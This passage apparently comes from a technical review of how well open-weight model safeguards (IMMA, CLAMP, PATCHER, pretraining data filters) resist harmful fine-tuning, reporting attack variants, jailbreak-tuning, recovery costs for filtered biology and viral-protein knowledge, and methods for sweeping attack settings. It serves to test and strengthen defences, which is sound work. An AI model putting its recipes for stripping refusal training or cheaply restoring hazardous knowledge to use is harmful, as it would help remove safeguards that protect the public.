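CONDNUM is the best test of the optimiser, because Li and colleagues had already given the attacker the best learning rate for each dataset. The attacker kept the image classifier fixed and trained only a final layer to recognise new categories. Replacing plain stochastic gradient descent with Adam lowered the ratio on all four datasets, from 5.61 to 0.93 for flower species and from 35.58 to 10.09 for 196 vehicle models. On the vehicle dataset, the switch raised the defended model's average accuracy from 7.8% to 15.6%,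 above the 11.7% that the undefended model reached with the original optimiser. A tester who swept the learning rate but never changed the optimiser would have missed Adam's effect.

#### Training data

Li and colleagues next kept the settings fixed and changed the data. In one test, they kept the 20 images but replaced the captions, which had named the artist, with descriptions of the style. IMMA's ratio for Van Gogh fell from 17.63 to 6.46. They traced this to the layers that connect text to images, where the defence's changes to the weights amplified the protected artist's name 58 to 111 times, but other artists' names only 11 to 15 times. Much of the protection therefore depended on the name, and the attacker could avoid that part by not using it.

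In another test, they took the images from a different image generator. IMMA's ratio fell from 21.80 to 10.28 for Kilian Eng, but only from 18.62 to 17.13 for Edlin. They also changed the pixels slightly, guided by the defended model's own gradients. Combining all three changes usually weakened the defences most, and for McKernan it took IMMA from 23.57 to −1.53. But in two of the ten combinations of defence and artist, a single change worked better than all three, so a tester can't assume that adding more changes always makes an attack stronger.

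The language-model tests covered only CLAMP and changed only the data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 1.5 to 2 billion parameters on 238 harmful requests and answers, then scored the models' answers to 358 other requests. After the standard attack, the defended models gave harmful answers to between 0.56% and 4.81% of the requests, depending on the model and the judge. When the attackers used an automated search to tailor text to the defended model and added it to the training requests, the range rose to between 59.84% and 82.34%. Random text picked from an equally large number of candidates led to rates at least 45 percentage points lower.

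The low rates after the standard attack are weaker evidence for the defence than they appear. For one of the three models, the published ratio implies that even the undefended reference answered only about 6% of requests harmfully after the same attack. Fine-tuning on the tailored data raised that model's rate to 59.8% with the defence and 57.8% without it. The original test therefore used a weak attack, and the defence made little difference against a strong one. The defended model's score alone would not have revealed either problem.

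#### Starting weights

Many different sets of weights compute the same function but can train differently, because the gradient depends on the individual weights as well as on the output. SpecDef exploits this to slow training. An attacker can also exploit it by altering the released weights before fine-tuning without changing the model's outputs.

Li and colleagues tried one such change on both the image generators and the reference. For Kinkade, the ratio fell from 18.43 to 4.81 with IMMA and from 30.52 to 7.01 with CLAMP. It fell for all five artists under both defences, again mainly because the attacks on the defended models improved. An evaluation that always starts from the weights exactly as released therefore relies on an assumption that few papers mention. These experiments do not show how much the same change would matter for language models.

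#### Defenders who expect the change

A developer could respond by including the new attack in the defence's training. Li and colleagues tried this by building IMMA with five different captions instead of one. The new defence was no better against captions that left out the artist's name. The ratio for Van Gogh was 6.48, compared with 6.46 before. But all five of the defender's captions contained the name, so the training did not include this attack. Training on captions without the name would have been a stricter test.

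Their experiment with the learning rate is more informative. They rebuilt IMMA and CLAMP with a simulated attacker who used a rate of 0.0003, then attacked at the same rate. The ratios were lower than in the original test for every artist, and less than half as high in nine of ten cases. For CLAMP, they were also lower than when the simulated attacker had used the wrong rate, although some of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. So a mismatch between the simulated and real learning rates can't be the whole explanation. These defences may be worse at stopping attacks that move the weights further.

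### PATCHER: a partial exception

PATCHER, the defence introduced in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, has held up better under such changes, at least in its developers' tests. Like TAR, it trains against simulated attacks, but it uses longer ones and reuses each one many times.

PATCHER alternates between two stages. In the attack stage, it fine-tunes all the weights on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. In the defence stage, it returns to the weights from before the attack and trains them for 1,000 steps to minimise

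α L_s(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L_s(θ)

where L_s is again the loss on safe answers to harmful requests and α is 0.5. The model learns to refuse both as it stands and with the attack's changes added to its weights. The developers repeat the cycle 15 times. Because each simulated attack serves for 1,000 defence steps, the whole procedure takes only 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training.

The mathematical case for longer simulated attacks is Proposition 1 in the paper. PATCHER approximates its updates in the same way as TAR. Let σ be the size of the resulting error relative to the correct gradient. If the simulated attack lasts T_train steps and the real one T_test steps, with T_train no greater than T_test, then for small learning rates

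σ ≤ η [M₋ T_test + M₊ G (T_test − T_train)] + smaller terms

M₋ and M₊ are upper limits on the curvature of the harmful loss and the safe loss, and G limits how large the harmful gradient can be compared with the safe one. The bound gets smaller as T_train gets closer to T_test.

In an invented example, M₋, M₊ and G are all 1, η is 0.0001 and the real attack lasts 2,000 steps. A simulated attack of 300 steps then gives a bound of about 0.37, and simulating all 2,000 steps lowers it to 0.20. The first term remains even when the lengths match, so the bound doesn't fall to zero.

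The proposition assumes that the real attacker uses plain gradient descent with the same data and learning rate as the simulated one, so it offers no assurance against an attacker who changes anything other than the number of steps. It also limits the error in the defender's training signal, not the harmfulness of the model after an attack. It does give a reason to expect longer simulations to help, and the experiments partly support this. Protection improved quickly as the simulated attack grew from 50 to 300 steps, but improved little beyond that.

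#### The main results

The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B. The standard attack fine-tuned the model for 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 school mathematics problems. With ordinary safety training, the attack success rates on requests from AdvBench, BeaverTails and HEx-PHI were 56.0%, 38.8% and 58.6%. With PATCHER they were 18.2%, 18.1% and 26.5%, averaged over five seeds. PATCHER also helped on a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, but that model still complied with more than half of the requests from AdvBench and HEx-PHI.

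The size of the advantage depends heavily on the judge. With the language model Qwen3-Max as the main judge, PATCHER was about 30 percentage points ahead of ordinary safety training on average over the three collections. When four other language models judged the same experiment, PATCHER was still ahead, but by only 3 to 6 points. A student's labels give the main judge some support, since the student marked 137 of 650 sampled answers as harmful and Qwen3-Max marked 139. But only 108 answers were marked as harmful by both, so the 30-point figure should not be taken as precise.

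#### Changing the attack on PATCHER

The developers also tested many variations of the attack, more than most papers do. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over the three collections. Each row is for the standard attack with the change described, and Qwen3-Max is always the judge.

| Change to the attack | Ordinary safety training (%) | PATCHER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 20.9 |
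| Learning rate doubled | 57.3 | 44.7 |
| Learning rate five times as high | 79.9 | 64.4 |
| Learning rate ten times as high | 70.2 | 59.1 |
| RMSProp as the optimiser | 55.7 | 44.9 |
| Muon as the optimiser | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Warm-up of 20 steps | 38.9 | 23.9 |
| General instructions instead of mathematics | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Harmful examples from Toxic-DPO | 57.5 | 48.1 |
| All harmless examples first, then all harmful ones | 44.5 | 30.8 |
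| Preference loss, then the usual loss | 46.8 | 44.6 |
| LoRA with rank 32 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| LoRA with rank 32, learning rate five times as high | 67.5 | 61.0 |

Doubling the learning rate more than doubled the harm measured for PATCHER, and a fivefold increase tripled it. PATCHER's developers acknowledge this weakness and suggest simulating attackers who use a wider range of learning rates and optimisers. A short warm-up raised PATCHER's average by only three points, whereas TAR was sensitive to warm-up.

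Muon had a success rate of 4.0% against PATCHER and only 7.1% against ordinary safety training, so the attack was weak with or without PATCHER. These two rates are among the lowest in the table, but they are almost no evidence about the defence, although its developers take the 4.0% as a sign that Muon poses no threat. The paper lists no separate learning rate for Muon, which suggests that the test kept the standard 0.00001. In Rosati and colleagues' experiments, Muon also learned little at that rate, even without SpecDef, and needed a rate five times as high to pass 60% within the limit. A tester who changes the optimiser therefore has to search for a suitable learning rate again.

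The same thing happened with LoRA. At the standard learning rate, LoRA fine-tuning barely affected either model, and a tester who stopped there could have reported that PATCHER kept harmful answers below 1%. At five times that rate, PATCHER's harmful answers averaged 61.0%. The stronger attack did not ruin the model, which scored 19.1% on school mathematics, slightly higher than the 16.6% after the weaker attack.

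Changing the data also removed much of the protection. The developers had built PATCHER with harmful examples from BeaverTails, and the standard attack used other examples from the same collection. When they took the harmful examples from Toxic-DPO instead, the attack's success rate on AdvBench rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. The same attack succeeded 76.1% of the time against ordinary safety training, whose results varied by about six points between seeds, so PATCHER had no clear advantage on AdvBench. It did better on HEx-PHI, where the attack succeeded 57.3% of the time, compared with 71.1% for ordinary safety training. Replacing the harmless mathematics problems in the data with general instructions doubled the attack's average success rate against PATCHER, although the number of harmful examples stayed the same.

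Changing the loss could erase PATCHER's advantage over ordinary safety training. The usual loss only makes harmful answers more likely, whereas a preference loss also makes refusals less likely. PATCHER was 2.2 points better in one version of the preference attack and 1.4 points worse in another. The probability of refusals fell sharply during these attacks, which suggests that the attacks moved the weights in directions the simulated attacks hadn't covered.

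PATCHER still did better than ordinary safety training in most of the tests, so the changes did not defeat it the way they defeated IMMA or MIMA. But an attacker can choose the most harmful setting in the table. The most harmful result was 64.4% for PATCHER and 79.9% for ordinary safety training. PATCHER's was about a fifth lower, compared with about three fifths lower under the standard attack. Both percentages come from trying a few settings one at a time, and a search over combinations could raise either one.

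## Setting the budget in steps, examples and money

The standard attack on PATCHER lasted 2,000 steps, and none of the changes in the table made it longer. Anyone who holds the weights can keep training for as long as their data, hardware and money allow. Testers usually express this limit in steps, which are easy to count but a poor guide to the resources an attack requires.

### Why step counts mislead

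If an attacker has N distinct examples, goes through all of them E times and puts b examples in each batch, the run takes

steps = N × E / b

The attack by Zloczower and colleagues made three passes over 9,000 examples in batches of eight, so it took 9,000 × 3 / 8 = 3,375 steps. The same three passes would take about 422 steps in batches of 64 and 27,000 steps in batches of one, though the model would see each example three times in every case. In batches of eight, 3,375 steps could also mean one pass over 27,000 different examples or 270 passes over 100.

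The number of steps still matters because, together with the learning rate, it limits how far the weights can move. Under AdamW, one step changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate at most. At the same learning rates, 422 steps can move the weights only about an eighth as far as 3,375 steps. An attacker who uses larger batches will usually raise the learning rate to compensate. The number of distinct examples limits how much new information the model can learn.

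Examples also differ in length. Zloczower and colleagues cut theirs off at 512 tokens, so each step used at most 4,096 tokens. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps, or about 30,500 per step, more than seven times as many. The word "example" is also ambiguous. O'Brien and colleagues counted 80,000 examples in a source of 24,453 documents, presumably because the training program split long documents into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens.

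O'Brien and colleagues also listed the largest attacks in earlier attempts to recover hazardous biology knowledge. The table shows their own alongside three of these, including one by Łucki and colleagues against unlearning methods. The last column is batch size times steps, which is the number of examples the model saw, counting repeats.

| Attack | Distinct examples | Batch size | Steps | Examples seen |
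|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

For the earlier work, each number is the largest in any experiment, so the numbers in a row may come from different runs, and the last column is an upper limit. The attack by Łucki and colleagues was six times as long as the one by Tamirisa and colleagues when measured in steps, but may have been about a twentieth as long when measured in examples seen.

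The amount of computing depends mainly on the size of the model and the number of tokens:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The formula allows about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process each token and four more to compute the gradient. It doesn't include batch size. To convert operations into money, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI training, reaches 34% of its peak of 989 trillion operations per second and rents for $4 an hour. At those rates, an exaFLOP (10¹⁸ operations) costs about $3.30.

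The attack by Zloczower and colleagues used at most 13.8 million tokens, so it would cost a little over two dollars on a model with eight billion parameters. The real price could be several times higher because small batches use the hardware inefficiently, but even fifty attempts would probably cost no more than a few hundred dollars in total.

### Seventy-two longer attacks

Zloczower and colleagues tested whether a defence that resists an attack early on still resists it later. They applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD), which cover three of the four loss templates, to four chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B). They attacked each of the 24 defended models and the four undefended originals at three peak learning rates, for 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones.

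During each run, they saved 21 checkpoints (copies of the model). The first came after one step and the last after 3,375, with the gaps growing by roughly the same factor each time. They scored every checkpoint for harmfulness with StrongREJECT and for capability with 600 questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks. The main experiment alone required judging almost 1.8 million answers.

Harmfulness rose from release to the end of the run in all 72 defended runs, by between 0.022 and 0.520 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.372. Some increase is not very surprising after three passes over thousands of harmful answers, and an increase of 0.022 is almost nothing. The comparison with the undefended models is more informative. At the highest learning rate, the defences made practically no difference to how harmful Llama-3.1 was by the end. Its six defended versions finished with scores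 between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version finished at 0.528.

In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over the same range of training tokens as in the undefended model. So the attack often began to work before repeating any example. Where the defended and undefended models became harmful at about the same point in training, the defence probably never protected much against this attack, so longer training can't have defeated it.

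VAA on Zephyr was the exception. Its harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any of the three learning rates, but the defense made the model much less capable. The defended model answered 42.5% of the capability questions correctly before the attack and 37.8% after the attack at the highest learning rate, compared with 66.4% for the original Zephyr.

Several other runs show why capability has to be reported alongside harmfulness. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness at the highest learning rate peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while capability dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%, about the level of guessing. An attacker would have no use for that final model and would look for an earlier checkpoint. CTRAP is supposed to make a model collapse under harmful fine-tuning, but on Zephyr harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while capability fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%. That loss of about an eighth would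 narrowly fail a rule that allows a tenth. With Vaccine on Llama-2, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and capability also rose, from 45.1% to 53.7%.

These results come from one harmful dataset and one training objective, with a single seed for each run. The three learning rates are different attacks, so they don't show how much a result would vary if someone repeated the same attack. Repeated runs matter most for VAA on Zephyr, because a model that resists an attack can fail when the training examples are in a different order, as happened with RepNoise and TAR. The capability questions were also not fully independent, since Zloczower and colleagues had used them to choose the settings for four of the defences. SAM-unlearning was designed to remove biology knowledge, and they had to adapt it to refusing harmful requests, so its failure here is weak evidence about the original method.

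### How to read a cost curve

Zloczower and colleagues plot harmfulness and capability against the amount of training and call the results cost curves. Readers can use them to compare when the defended and undefended models cross the harmfulness threshold in the threat model. For example, if the threshold is 0.3 and the undefended model reaches it after 50 steps but the defended model takes 400, the defence has made the attacker train eight times as long.

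The training axis is usually logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal ratios, which can make a trivial delay look impressive. For example, a delay from 50 steps to 400 looks as wide as one from 5,000 to 40,000. For an eight-billion-parameter model and batches of 4,096 tokens, the first delay adds about 23 cents to the attacker's bill at the prices above, and the second about 23 dollars.

The next step is to check the model's capability at the crossing point. If it is below the floor, the attack hasn't yet succeeded, but another checkpoint may be both harmful and capable enough. The attacker needs only one such checkpoint, at any learning rate, so a reader should look at each curve separately, not at the average.

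The end of the curve shows whether the tester stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues advise testers of image classifiers to double the number of iterations, the steps in the search for an adversarial image, and check that this doesn't make the attack more successful. They can think of few realistic attackers who could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. For fine-tuning, the equivalent is that doubling the budget should not change the verdict. If the harmfulness threshold is 0.3, a model that scores 0.15 after 1,000 steps and 0.17 after 2,000 passes both times. If the second score is 0.35, the first verdict depended on where the tester stopped. The tester should then report the crossing point, or keep doubling if the verdict is still in doubt, up to the limit in the threat model.

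Passing this check is weaker evidence of robustness for fine-tuning than for images. In the image studies, the attacker could change a picture only up to a fixed limit, so extra iterations searched the same limited space and success eventually levelled off. In fine-tuning, extra steps also let the weights move further, so success may never level off, and a defence that survives 2,000 steps might still fail at 20,000.

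A curve can also flatten because of the learning-rate schedule. Under cosine decay, the last part of a run hardly changes the weights. In the 3,375-step attack, the steps after 2,292 are nearly a third of the run but contribute only about 6% of the summed learning rate if the schedule decays to zero, as it usually does. Comparing the last two checkpoints is therefore a poor substitute for doubling the budget, which requires a new run with the schedule stretched over twice as many steps.

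Repeating examples causes a similar problem. After step 1,125, the models in this experiment trained on no new examples. A curve that levels off in the second epoch may mean the attacker has run out of new examples. A tester can check this by doubling the steps in one run and the number of distinct examples in another.

### Pretraining filters

More examples should help an attacker most when the safeguard works by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, an Anthropic study, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data. This reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to chance and preserved useful abilities. The developer of an open-weight model also has to know how much it would cost someone to put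 the knowledge back.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to do this with two passes over the biology documents from WMDP, in batches of 16. They ran the attack four times, twice with full-parameter fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. Their filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, the longest such attack on a language model of this size for which they could find published details at the time. Training on harmless Wikipedia text left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text.

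The result is impressive compared with other safeguards, but the filter had removed only a modest amount of measurable knowledge. On WMDP's biology questions, the unfiltered model scored 52.8% and the two filtered models about 40%. Many of these questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made a stricter set by dropping the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. On this set, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered ones about 34%, so an attacker had only about nine percentage points to recover. The models were weak partly because O'Brien and colleagues limited costs by stopping training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the standard test. With a more capable model, the filter would have more knowledge to remove, so an attacker would have more to recover.

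Researchers also differ somewhat on what the 10,000 steps mean. O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resistant for up to 10,000 steps, which suggests that an attacker needs more. Maiwald and colleagues cite the same experiment as showing that recovery takes up to 10,000 steps, which means that an attacker needs no more than that. They estimate that one full-parameter run takes about ten hours on a single H200, a newer Nvidia processor, and costs $50. The formula above gives a similar figure, $42. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the attack is small in absolute terms. Someone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more, at little extra cost.

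The figure of 10,000 steps also applies only to the documents O'Brien and colleagues used. When Rosati and colleagues trained a filtered model on WMDP questions, it needed only about 126 steps to pass 60%. O'Brien and colleagues say that other attacks would probably recover more than theirs did.

### Recovery costs in protein models

Maiwald and colleagues measured the cost of recovery more directly, in protein language models. These models learn by predicting hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in protein sequences. Biologists use them, for instance, to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release the weights, and some remove viral sequences from the training data to make misuse harder.

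The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The broadest filter also removed similar proteins from other organisms, for a total of 4.8% of the sequences. It made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and had almost no effect on other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins grew with model size, because the unfiltered models improved faster.

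They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences and counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. This is better than using a fixed score because it shows when the filter has stopped making a difference. The table gives the compute needed to restore prediction of hidden amino acids in the group of viral proteins that took longest, those from unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. Each figure is a range because they tested the models only at intervals.

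| Parameters | Computing (exaFLOPs) | Cost in H100 time |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | under 0.04 | under 15 cents |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1.00–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

Restoring other abilities, or performance on other viruses, costs less. Restoring the largest model's predictions about mutations took between 4.8 and 7.1 exaFLOPs, or about $16 to $23. In the 650-million-parameter model, performance on proteins from human-infecting viruses had recovered by the first test, at a cost of at most about $2. The highest cost in the table is therefore for one of the least worrying groups of viruses, so an evaluator interested in dangerous capabilities should estimate the cost of restoring those separately.

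Step counts alone would not show most of this. The full fine-tuning run lasted 5,000 steps, half as many as the attack by O'Brien and colleagues, but each step used 262,144 tokens, so the run used more than four times as many tokens in total. That was still only 0.4% of the models' pretraining tokens.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the rising cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. The trend supports this, but it comes from one family of models with one seed per size. The cost would also have to rise far above $79 to stop a determined group. The researchers tested only full-parameter fine-tuning and mention that cheaper attacks may exist. Their tests measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, not its ability to cause harm.

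### Data as the remaining barrier

These prices exclude the cost of finding and preparing the data. O'Brien and colleagues think this work could become the main bottleneck for language models. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make, and from this they infer that good data for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. On that estimate, the data would cost hundreds of times as much as the computing.

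The $200,000 may overstate the cost of the attack data, because it also paid for test questions, and the attack used only the training documents, many of them biology papers that somebody else had written. It may also understate what more hazardous data would cost, because WMDP deliberately avoids the most dangerous material, and collecting that could take more expertise. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody yet understands how the effort put into such a dataset affects the strength of the attack. Casper and colleagues are also unsure whether data is a meaningful barrier, and note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

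For protein models, most of the relevant sequences are already public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering public sequences out of the training data slows or deters people but does not block them. It cites an experiment with Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model trained without viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Fine-tuning on sequences from 110 harmful human viruses partly restored the missing abilities. GovAI adds that such work has historically taken time and skill, which a budget in processor-hours doesn't include. If coding agents can do more of the work, the time and skill needed will shrink too.

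Restricting access to the data might therefore protect a filtered model better than the filter alone. A finding by Maiwald and colleagues supports this. When they removed only some viral families from the pretraining data, performance fell mostly on those families, so the models could not simply work out the missing material from related viruses.

But another of their experiments shows that an attacker may make some progress without the forbidden data. They fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its average correlation with measurements for viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, the same training closed only 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed well ahead, so the filter still had an effect.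 The data company Scale AI similarly reports that filtered biological models can retain harmful knowledge that common techniques can recover. A test that assumes the attacker has no viral data should therefore still include fine-tuning on the closest data available.

### Claimed and confirmed resistance

Differences in units also complicate the most direct comparison between developers' claims and outside findings. Casper and colleagues found in a review of research on defences that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Outside testers who attacked these defences could confirm resistance to several hundred steps at best. Ordinary safety fine-tuning and unlearning usually failed within dozens of steps, and methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

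The claims are given in examples and the confirmations in steps, so comparing them requires the batch size. With batches of 64, 300 steps cover 19,200 examples and the two could agree, but with batches of four they cover only 1,200. Six of the ten earlier attacks listed by O'Brien and colleagues used batches of four or fewer, which suggests that the gap is real in many cases, but nobody can work out its size from the published comparison. Some tests can't be converted between the two units at all. For example, OpenAI assumed a well-resourced attacker when it tested its open-weight model gpt-oss, but according to O'Brien and colleagues it didn't publish the number of examples, the batch size or the number of steps.

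RepNoise's developers reported resistance to as many as 10,000 harmful examples, but Qi and colleagues largely undid the defence with 100 harmless ones. The claim of 10,000 steps for pretraining filters comes from the people who built the models, two of whom, O'Brien and Casper, also led the review. Rosati and colleagues' sweep is an outside test, but it used different data and a different measure of success. To confirm or refute the claim, an independent group would have to repeat the attack on the same documents, search for better settings, and report the examples, tokens and cost as well as the steps.

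## Searching for the strongest attack within the budget

A budget limits an attacker's total resources but lets them choose how to use them. An attacker with enough for forty runs could use the same learning rate every time or try forty different ones. The worst-case harm defined earlier depends on the attacker's best choice. Nobody can calculate that choice in advance, so testers search for it by running many versions of the attack, which is called a sweep.

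### The steps of a sweep

1. Fix the budget, including the number of runs and the length of the longest one. A tester who leaves this open can stop searching whenever the result looks good.
2. Define the search space, which lists the settings that may vary and the values each can take.
3. Run the trials. In each trial, a program picks settings, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the released model and scores it for harmfulness and capability.
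4. Discard every trial that breaks the capability constraint.
5. Keep the most harmful of the remaining models.
6. Repeat the winner, both by scoring the same model on new requests and by training again with the same settings and new seeds.

The way the program draws its values matters as well as the range. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues let the learning rate vary from 0.000001 to 0.001 and drew rates evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives each tenfold interval a third of the random draws. If they had drawn rates evenly on a linear scale, about 90% would have been above 0.0001, and the search would hardly have tested the lower ones.

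### How many trials a search needs

The simplest method is random search, which draws every setting independently of earlier results. Suppose a trial counts as a hit if its settings are among the most harmful 5% of the search space. One trial misses with probability 0.95, so the chance that n independent trials include at least one hit is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 40 random trials, the chance that at least one lands among the most harmful 5% of settings is 87%. *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits* (2015) mentions a "rule of 59", named for the 59 trials needed to raise that chance to 95%. The rule holds regardless of how harmfulness depends on the settings, so random search is a useful baseline for judging other methods.

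But a setting in the top 5% may still be much weaker than the best one. If only 1% of the search space contains settings that defeat a defence, 40 random trials have a 33% chance of finding one, and raising that chance to 95% takes 299 trials.

Small regions like this arise when an attacker has to get several settings right at once. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, explains that the number of trials can grow exponentially with the number of settings that matter. In its example, three such settings require 23 trials for a 95% chance of success, which is what the formula gives if half the range of each setting is good. Six such settings would require 191 trials. Settings that make no difference don't reduce the chance of success in a random search, so a tester who is unsure whether a setting matters can include it. A grid search tries every combination, so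 each extra setting multiplies the number of runs, and testing three values for each of six settings already takes 729 runs.

Guided search uses the results so far to choose the next trial. Hossain and colleagues used Optuna, a guided-search program that Akiba, Sano and colleagues introduced in *Optuna* (2019). One of its methods is the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), which *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (2023) traces to work by Bergstra and colleagues in 2011. TPE divides the trials into those with the best results and the rest. For each setting, it estimates how common every value is in each group, then picks a value that is much more common in the best group. If the most harmful models mostly came from learning rates near 0.0002 while the others were spread across the range, the next trial will probably use a rate near 0.0002.

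The formula for independent trials doesn't apply to such a search. According to Optuna's documentation, TPE by default draws only the first ten trials at random. Those ten have a 40% chance of a hit, and the settings for the other thirty depend on their results. The later trials may do much better than random draws if the early results point towards the strong settings, or worse if the strong settings lie in a small region that no early trial came near. *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits* notes that it is unclear how to tell whether a guided method is beating random search without running random search too. A tester could therefore reserve part of the budget for random trials.

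A guided search can also waste trials if it ignores the capability constraint. Hossain and colleagues used Optuna to maximize the harmfulness score and waited until after the search to remove models that had lost too much capability. A search guided by harmfulness alone may keep returning to settings that ruin the model, leaving few valid trials out of the forty. TPE can account for a constraint during the search, which should waste fewer trials.

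### Lucky seeds and lucky scores

The result of a trial also depends on its seed, as the repeated attacks on RepNoise and TAR showed. If an attack works 30% of the time, a tester who runs it once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail. Five independent runs reduce the chance of seeing only failures to 17% (0.7⁵), so even five failures are not strong evidence that the attack doesn't work.

A tester with a fixed number of runs has to choose between repeating settings and trying new ones. *Quantity vs. Quality* (2020) considers this choice for reinforcement learning, where results also vary between seeds, and compares random searches with one, three and five runs per setting. With forty runs, a random search can try forty settings once, thirteen three times or eight five times, which gives it an 87%, 49% or 34% chance of including a setting in the top 5%. This favours trying many settings once and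 then repeating only the most promising, although a single unlucky run can still eliminate a strong attack.

The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high, because a trial is more likely to come first if its errors are in its favour. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated it with candidates that all had the same true accuracy, about 60%, on tests of 500 questions. On average, the best score was too high by 1.5 percentage points with three candidates and by 4.0 points with fifty.

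The error depends on how much of the variation between trials is noise. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives a formula for it. Leaving aside any error that all candidates share, the winner's score is too high by an average of

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the candidates, and κ is the expected maximum of one standard normal draw per candidate, about 2.16 for forty candidates. Suppose harmfulness scores in a sweep have a standard deviation of 0.10. If real differences account for 90% of the variance, the highest score is about 0.02 too high. If they account for half, it is about 0.11 too high, which could turn a pass into a failure.

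Tests of safeguards should separate luck in training from luck in measurement. A lucky seed produces a more harmful model, which the attacker can keep, whereas a lucky choice of test requests or a judge's error only raises the score. Scoring the highest-scoring model again on new requests removes the luck in measurement and gives a fair estimate of how harmful that model is. Retraining with new seeds shows how often the attack works, and therefore how many attempts an attacker should expect to need.

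Suppose the best model in a sweep scores 0.62, then 0.58 on new requests. Five new runs with the same settings score 0.20, 0.25, 0.55, 0.22 and 0.30. An attacker with enough attempts can get the model that scored 0.58, so worst-case harm is at least about that high, even though the developer might prefer to report the five-run average of 0.30. Judging by the new runs, perhaps one attempt in five gives a similar result, but five runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

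*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) gives a real example from a different field, the search for reward functions in reinforcement learning. It compared a guided method, CMA-ES, with random search, scoring each candidate on three seeds per task and then retesting each method's top three on ten new seeds per task. All three CMA-ES finalists scored lower on the retest, by 0.096 to 0.179, while all three random-search finalists scored higher, by 0.022 to 0.108. CMA-ES had the higher best score in the first test, 0.707 against 0.610, but on the retest its winner scored 0.596 and random search's winner scored 0.632. The winner's curse is consistent with the CMA-ES declines but cannot explain the random-search improvements. The two groups were retested with different seeds, which may account for part of the reversal.

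Selection bias also affects comparisons between a defended model and the undefended reference. Zhang and colleagues simulated two equally good systems that receive unequal amounts of searching. If a tester tries fifty attacks on the undefended model and three on the defended one, the defence appears to help even if it does nothing, because the best of fifty scores is inflated more than the best of three. A longer search is also more likely to find a truly stronger attack. Both models should therefore get the same number of trials, with a separate search for each because the best settings may differ.

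### TamperBench: twenty-one models and nine attacks

TamperBench applies this procedure on a larger scale than most evaluations of defences. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including several with published defences, against nine attacks. Six fine-tune the model on harmful examples: ordinary full-parameter fine-tuning, LoRA, fine-tuning on examples translated into French, and three forms of jailbreak-tuning. Jailbreak-tuning adds a fixed phrase or framing to the harmful examples so that the model learns to comply when it appears. Two more attacks fine-tune the model on harmless data. The ninth, an embedding attack, leaves the weights unchanged and optimises the numerical input to the model.

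Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each combination of a model and a fine-tuning attack, or 6,720 trials in total. They used one fixed configuration for the embedding attack because each run took seven to eight times as much compute. From each set of 40, they removed the models whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen by more than 10% of its original value, then reported the most harmful remaining model, as measured by StrongREJECT score.

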